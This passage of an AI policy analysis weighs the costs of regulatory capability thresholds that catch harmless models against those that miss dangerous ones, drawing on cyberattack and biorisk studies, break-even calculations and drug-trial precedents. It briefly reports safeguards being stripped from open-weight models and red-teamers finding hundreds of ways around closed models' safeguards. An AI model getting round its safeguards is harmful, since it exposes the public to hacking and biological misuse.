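In September 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Early in November, Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still seen no matching increase in the exploitation of flaws.

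Three weeks later, the centre announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and attackers had reportedly used one of the same tools against the European Commission. The attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Some of the rise may reflect investigators getting better at recognising AI in an attack, and nobody has yet estimated what the rise has cost.

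In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a year of Anthropic's investigations into attackers who used AI. They question the usual assumption that attackers who are more technically sophisticated, or who use more techniques, are more dangerous. If that assumption is wrong, AI may already have made skill a poorer guide to danger, and threat models that assume unskilled attackers can do little harm need revising.

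Biology appears to have no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks.

### Why the harm is different in kind

Over-inclusion regularly burdens people, mostly developers and users. A dangerous AI model that the rule misses will usually cause no disaster, but occasionally it may cause an enormous one. Righetti's model assumes that a single epidemic would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people.

Experience is therefore a poor guide to whether a margin is wide enough. If the yearly risk of an epidemic were 1.5%, there would still be an 86% chance of ten years without one. If the risk were a fifth of that, 0.3%, the chance would be 97%. Ten years without an epidemic would barely help a regulator tell which of the two risks was the real one.

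When a threshold misses a dangerous model, most of the people harmed will have had no part in its release. The attackers who released the NotPetya worm in 2017 designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it did serious harm around the world. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $10 billion. A developer pays for its own compliance but would bear only a small part of a loss like that, unless courts held it liable. It therefore has a reason to prefer a narrower margin than the public would choose.

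Publishing a model's weights makes a mistake permanent. Something similar happened with hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tools in April 2017, the agency could not take them back, and within two months attackers had used them in two major worms, WannaCry and NotPetya.

Model weights spread in a similar way. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after OpenAI released it. They warn that the dangers of an open model may become clear only after someone has seriously misused it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation. The testing organisation FAR.AI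 found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses for every user at once.

A release is permanent, but its harm can lessen over time as defenders patch software and rival models make it matter less. How much this counts depends on how the red line is defined. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a Washington think tank's report on Chinese AI, argues for judging models by what they can do, regardless of how far they trail the best. On that view, a dangerous open model is still a miss even if a stronger one already exists.

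### Does AI add much to what attackers already have?

Sceptics reply that most of this harm is hypothetical, because attackers can already use the internet, commercial hacking tools and help from one another. Evidence from 2026 has weakened this argument much more in cybersecurity than in biology.

It is no longer plausible that AI cannot carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended network. Zero Energy's conditions leave room for doubt about whether this applies to real companies, but the models did more than repeat known methods. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had never seen before in its simulated networks.

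The sceptics have a stronger case about damage. The National Cyber Security Centre found that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent attacks were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Matthew van der Merwe's study of the US power grid, listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, defines a catastrophic attack as a blackout that affects around 100 million people for about a week. That would be roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

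But the centre was describing attackers who relied largely on cheap open models, which trail the best closed models by several months. Its findings are good evidence that those models have not transformed hacking, though much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone released the weights of a model as capable as Astra.

The sceptics' best evidence in biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks related to making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, some with their biology safeguards removed. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

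Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, adds that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps, though this trend was not statistically significant either. The results make a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

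AI seems to help much more with knowledge than with handling cells and equipment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The gap between these results and those of the laboratory trial suggests that written plans, like those in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, overstate how close a novice is to a working weapon.

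Forecasters took the laboratory result as mildly reassuring. They had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and after they saw the actual figure, their median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

The trial cannot settle the question for newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic believes could give significant uplift. No repeat of the trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published. The forecasters expected such a repeat to find a 7% success rate with AI. If it instead found 25%, compared with 5% for the internet group, their median estimate of the yearly risk would rise to 0.7%.

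## Can the two kinds of cost be compared credibly?

A regulator can compare the two kinds of cost well enough to tell a duty that is clearly worth imposing from one that probably is not. Nobody can yet calculate how wide a safety margin should be, because the published estimates cover different duties and different harms, and each leaves out something the comparison needs.

### What a credible estimate needs

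A credible estimate of over-inclusion has to specify the duty that the rule imposes and count the models it wrongly catches. It should compare the rule with what would have happened without it, because a developer that would have run the same tests anyway loses nothing when a law requires them. It should give a range, and its author should have no stake in the answer. An estimate of under-inclusion should meet the same standards, but count the dangerous models that the rule misses.

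| Estimate | Names a duty | Counts models | Compares with no rule | Gives a range | Author without a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society: EU compliance | Yes | No | Yes | No | Favoured stricter rules |
| Rinehart: hours under US bills | Yes | No | Not clearly | Yes | Works for a free-market think tank |
| Anthropic: requests its filters block | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Nagle and Yue: savings from open models | No | No | Partly | No | Unclear |
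| Jia and colleagues: investment after GDPR | Yes, but a privacy law | No | Yes | Sampling error only | None apparent |
| Righetti: AI-assisted epidemics | No | No | Only with and without AI | Yes | None apparent |
| Halstead and Righetti: computer worms | No | No | Only with and without AI | Yes | None apparent |

None of these estimates measures how many models a threshold wrongly catches or misses. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will fall inside a compute margin, but not how many of those are harmless. The estimates of harm also describe what AI adds to a risk without identifying a duty that would reduce it, so a regulator can't use them to work out how much of the risk a wider margin would remove.

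### A break-even calculation

A regulator can still work out how much risk a margin would have to remove to pay for itself:

break-even cut in the chance of harm = total over-inclusion cost ÷ size of the harm

This example uses illustrative figures and treats a euro and a dollar as equal. Suppose a rule wrongly catches 41 models, as in the earlier 100-model example with an error-cost ratio of 100. If each costs €0.82 million, The Future Society's estimate for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the total is about €34 million. If the harm would cost €100 billion, roughly ten times the damage from NotPetya, the margin breaks even if it cuts the chance of that harm by 0.034 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,000. If the margin also prevents open releases worth €5 billion, it has to cut the chance by about 5 percentage points.

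| Change to the inputs | Total cost | Size of the harm | Cut needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €34 million | €100 billion | 0.034 |
| Twice as many models caught | €68 million | €100 billion | 0.068 |
| Compliance three times as expensive | €101 million | €100 billion | 0.10 |
| Smaller harm | €34 million | €10 billion | 0.34 |
| Larger harm | €34 million | €1 trillion | 0.0034 |
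| Four open models delayed by six months | €254 million | €100 billion | 0.25 |
| €5 billion of lost open releases | €5.03 billion | €100 billion | 5.0 |

The number of models and the cost of compliance hardly affect the answer. The size of the harm affects it a great deal, but a regulator cannot choose how large the harm is. The regulator does control whether the duty holds back open weights, and that decides the answer. Adding €5 billion for lost releases raises the required cut almost 150-fold.

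The €5 billion figure is probably too high for most rules. In the earlier example, permanently withholding an open model cost users $110 million, so the loss would reach about $4.5 billion only if all 41 models were open and their developers never released any of them.

Estimates of biological risk help show whether a margin could plausibly cut risk enough to justify its cost. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $800 billion at the $8 million per death that Righetti's figures imply. The margin that costs €34 million would need to cut the yearly risk of such an epidemic by 0.004 percentage points, and the one that costs €5.03 billion by 0.63 points. The central estimates in the previous section are that AI adds between 0.4 and 1.2 points to the yearly risk. The cheaper margin would have to remove at most about 1% of that added risk, while the more expensive one would have to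 remove at least half of it, and more than all of it on the lowest estimate. A margin alone seems unlikely to do the latter, since some of the risk comes from models that other developers have already released.

A margin that breaks even overall can still be too wide. In the 100-model example, the first 18 points of margin cost about €14 million per extra dangerous model caught, and the next 12 points cost about €200 million per model. A regulator who assessed the 30-point margin only as a whole would average the two figures and miss how little the outer 12 points achieve.

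### Does anyone know the error costs?

Kaivanto concludes that nobody can credibly identify the error costs for a general-purpose model. To find the cost of wrongly stopping an innovation, a regulator has to list what people would have done with it. To find the cost of wrongly allowing it, the regulator has to list how it could do harm. Both lists are manageable for a product with one use. But Kaivanto argues that they have no end for a general-purpose model, because it has careful, careless and criminal users, people can combine it with other tools, and copies spread easily across borders.

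This seems right about precise figures. The previous section's rough estimate of the expected cost of releasing one dangerous model ranged from $25 million to $500 million. Under the cutoff formula, a twentyfold range in the error-cost ratio moves the best trigger by 15 points, and the average safe and dangerous models in the example are only 20 points apart.

A regulator can sometimes compare the two costs even when the risk estimate is uncertain, because it only needs to know whether a duty's expected benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose a margin would cut the chance of a €100 billion harm by somewhere between 0.05 and 1 percentage point. A duty that costs €34 million would be worth imposing anywhere in that range, and one that costs €5 billion would not be worth imposing anywhere in it. A duty that costs €250 million would break even at a cut of 0.25 percentage points, which lies inside the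 range, so the regulator could not tell whether it was worth imposing.

Kaivanto's argument is also much stronger against some duties than others. If a rule wrongly requires a notification, users still get the model, so the regulator can estimate the cost without knowing what they do with it. If a rule wrongly blocks a release, the cost is the value of everything people would have used the model for, which nobody can list.

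Harms are as hard to list as lawful uses, but this matters less when a duty imposes little burden. A regulator can justify a notification requirement by pointing to one well-described danger, and any unlisted danger would only strengthen the case. This approach fails for a release ban, because the ban would also block lawful uses the regulator has not listed, and these would weaken the case for it.

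Kaivanto presents the method more as a structure for regulators' reasoning than as a source of exact estimates, and expects interest groups to contest every input. Ranges should narrow that dispute, though each side can still argue about where the ranges end.

### Waiting for better evidence

Kaivanto describes a "wait-and-monitor" zone between the error-cost ratios at which a regulator should always intervene and those at which it never should. Inside this zone, a test result can still change the decision, and the zone ends where almost no result could.

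In one illustration, Kaivanto sets "almost" at 0.4%. With that tolerance, the zone in the 100-model example covers error-cost ratios from about 0.01 to about 28,000. If d falls from 2 to 1, so that the test separates safe from dangerous models half as well, the zone shrinks to ratios between about 0.8 and 440. A poorer test therefore leaves less room for waiting, even though poor tests are a common reason for wanting to wait.

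A temporary hold on a release belongs in this zone. It preserves what economists call *option value*, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Kaivanto counts losing this option as part of the cost of wrongly allowing a harmful innovation.

Holding models back for more testing is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than the errors it prevents. Suppose developers want to release the 100 models in the example as open weights. Permanently withholding a harmless model costs $110 million, and missing a dangerous one costs 100 times as much. If a hold gives testers time to raise d from 2 to 3, the expected loss from errors falls by the equivalent of about 32 wrongful withholdings, or $3.5 billion, which is $35 million per model. A six-month delay cost $55 million in the earlier example, so holding every model is worthwhile only if the hold lasts less than about four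 months. A three-week delay like the one for gpt-oss would cost about $6 million per model.

Governments already use a form of this policy in regulatory sandboxes, where a firm tests a product under supervision, usually for about six months and on a limited scale. The limits keep the possible harm small enough for waiting to remain the best policy. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications of AI but not general-purpose models, because their uses are open-ended. Staged access to a closed model seems to reduce this problem, since the developer at least knows who the users are and can withdraw the model. It does less for an open-weight model, because the limits end when the developer publishes the weights.

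### How drug researchers did the sum

Medicine has a precedent for comparing the two kinds of cost. The usual statistical standard for drug trials allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug if it does not work. Approving a useless drug with side effects resembles under-inclusion, and rejecting one that works resembles over-inclusion. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines which standard would minimise the expected cost to patients for 25 of the most lethal diseases.

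The best standard was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer, so it would have been wrong to call the regulator too cautious in general.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in a working paper of the same name. They measured the severity of each disease with US health statistics:

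severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people with the disease)

The formula gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, 0.05 for prostate cancer, and 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment. They used the last figure as the cost per patient of approving a useless drug. For pancreatic cancer, wrongly rejecting a drug was therefore about ten times as costly per patient as wrongly approving one, but for prostate cancer it was less costly. They assumed that half of the drugs in trials work, and they counted the delay from each trial as a cost, because every additional participant makes all the other patients wait longer for an effective drug.

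Regulators of AI have no equivalent of these statistics. Nobody has counted deaths from AI-assisted weapons, and forecasts are a poor substitute for recorded deaths. Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous either. For a drug trial, it is reasonable to assume an even chance that the drug works, because doctors run the trial when they don't know. Trials of AI are also much smaller. The best trial sizes in the working paper were 1,027 patients per group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer, while the laboratory trial of AI and novices had 153 participants in total.

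Medical researchers can also ask the people who bear the risk. *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* describes a method MIT researchers developed to set a trial's standard from patients' preferences. People with a serious, fast-moving disease may accept more uncertainty to get a device sooner. An AI developer's customers can't make that choice for everyone else, because most victims of a dangerous model that the threshold missed would not be customers.

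Better data have not settled the matter even in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration has drafted guidance on Bayesian statistics, the broader family of methods. According to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach to trial design in that guidance still calibrates the trial to the chance of approving a drug that does not work.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also ran the calculation backwards, which needs no health statistics, to find which costs would justify the usual standard. For a trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, the usual standard was right only for a disease with a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25. If an AI regulator published its trigger and the scores behind it, outsiders could do the same calculation. In the 100-model example, a regulator that sets its trigger at 42 is acting as if a miss were 100 times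 as bad as a wrongful catch, whatever it says about its priorities. People could then argue about whether that ratio is right.

### Economic models of precaution

Economists have also studied how fast a society should adopt a technology that might do irreversible harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector chooses when to switch to a faster-growing technology that may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe, so the best plan is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

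The paper's illustration assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology also does more damage. Ten years without a disaster lower the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous from 20% to only about 13%.

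Acemoglu and Lensman's model multiplies the expected loss by the chance that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology. If every sector could switch back, there would be no reason to delay adoption. This supports the wider margins that Raman and colleagues recommend for open weights, which cannot be recalled once released. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that delaying adoption in only the most dangerous sectors can improve on letting firms decide. For AI, this suggests wide margins for a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons, and narrower ones elsewhere.

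The 40-year figure should not be used to set a safety margin. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the inputs to their economic model are extremely uncertain, and they assume damage of one to five times a sector's output. The technology they model also has one fixed risk that either materialises or does not, but developers release stronger AI models every few months, and a year without harm from the old ones is weak evidence about the new ones.

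They also assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that if people learn about harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially when they can reverse it. In that case, a wide margin would delay the evidence needed to narrow it. Gans also cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. The break-even calculation leaves out this kind of lost innovation because it counts only models that somebody built.

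Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both ways of learning. They find that the best protection against the worst case is for the regulator to cap how far a developer can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The cap works even if the developer knows more than the regulator or cares less about harm to others. For capability thresholds, this favours a trigger that is adjusted after each round of testing over one fixed in law for years. But the regulator has to calculate the cap from its own view of the benefits and harms, so Kaivanto's problem applies here too.

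*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the risk of catastrophe and the value lost to customers side by side, without converting them to a common unit, and lets the reader weigh them. Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. In one scenario, doing safety research first leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

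In that scenario, the two costs are easy to weigh. The policy is worthwhile if a catastrophe, defined as irreversible loss of human control over AI, is at least a fifth as bad as losing those five years of services. But the 75% is the judgement of one research group, the AI Futures Project, and the result also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Reporting the two costs separately makes the trade-off clearer but doesn't make either number more reliable.

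### When the harm is enormous

Comparing the two costs seems pointless when the potential harm is very large. At $8 million per death, an epidemic that killed 10 million people, the top of Righetti's range, would cost $80 trillion. Even the margin that costs €5.03 billion would pay for itself by cutting the chance of such an epidemic by 0.006 percentage points, a change too small for anyone to measure. If the harm is human extinction, the required cut is smaller still, and any margin appears to be worth its cost.

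Even when the potential harm is large, a measure is worthwhile only if it is effective. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates what share of GDP a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction. The starting case assumes a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. It also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Valuing a life at $10 million and giving no weight to future generations, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year.

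Jones then varied the inputs at random in 10 million simulations. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the starting case, the best amount falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective. The simulation percentages depend on the input ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that real spending would be wasted.

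A capability margin's effectiveness depends on how many additional dangerous models it catches. If it catches almost none, the size of the harm makes little difference. Jones's results still count against the view that existing rules are too expensive, since most of the runs justify spending far more than frontier developers spend on compliance.

One source of the enormous numbers is the value of all future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on that value, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, up to a limit. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's average US income.

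Kaivanto explains that the limit matters because someone who treats a harm as infinitely bad has stopped comparing costs, and an opponent can do the same with the benefits of innovation. One side would then stop every model, the other would allow every model, and no evidence could change either side's mind. Kaivanto also rejects the opposite shortcut of ignoring any risk below a fixed probability, because whether a small risk matters depends on the costs of error and the quality of the test.

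Precaution can also create dangers, and Kaivanto includes these in the cost of intervening. When governments phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, some of the substitutes were toxic in animal tests or made refrigeration more expensive in poor countries. A wide AI safety margin could similarly slow people who defend computer networks. Suppose it cuts the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by 0.5 percentage points by keeping models from attackers, but raises it by 0.2 points because hospitals and utilities find their security flaws later. The net cut is 0.3 points. If the increase were 0.6 points instead, the margin would do more harm than good, and the net harm would grow with the assumed size of the catastrophe.
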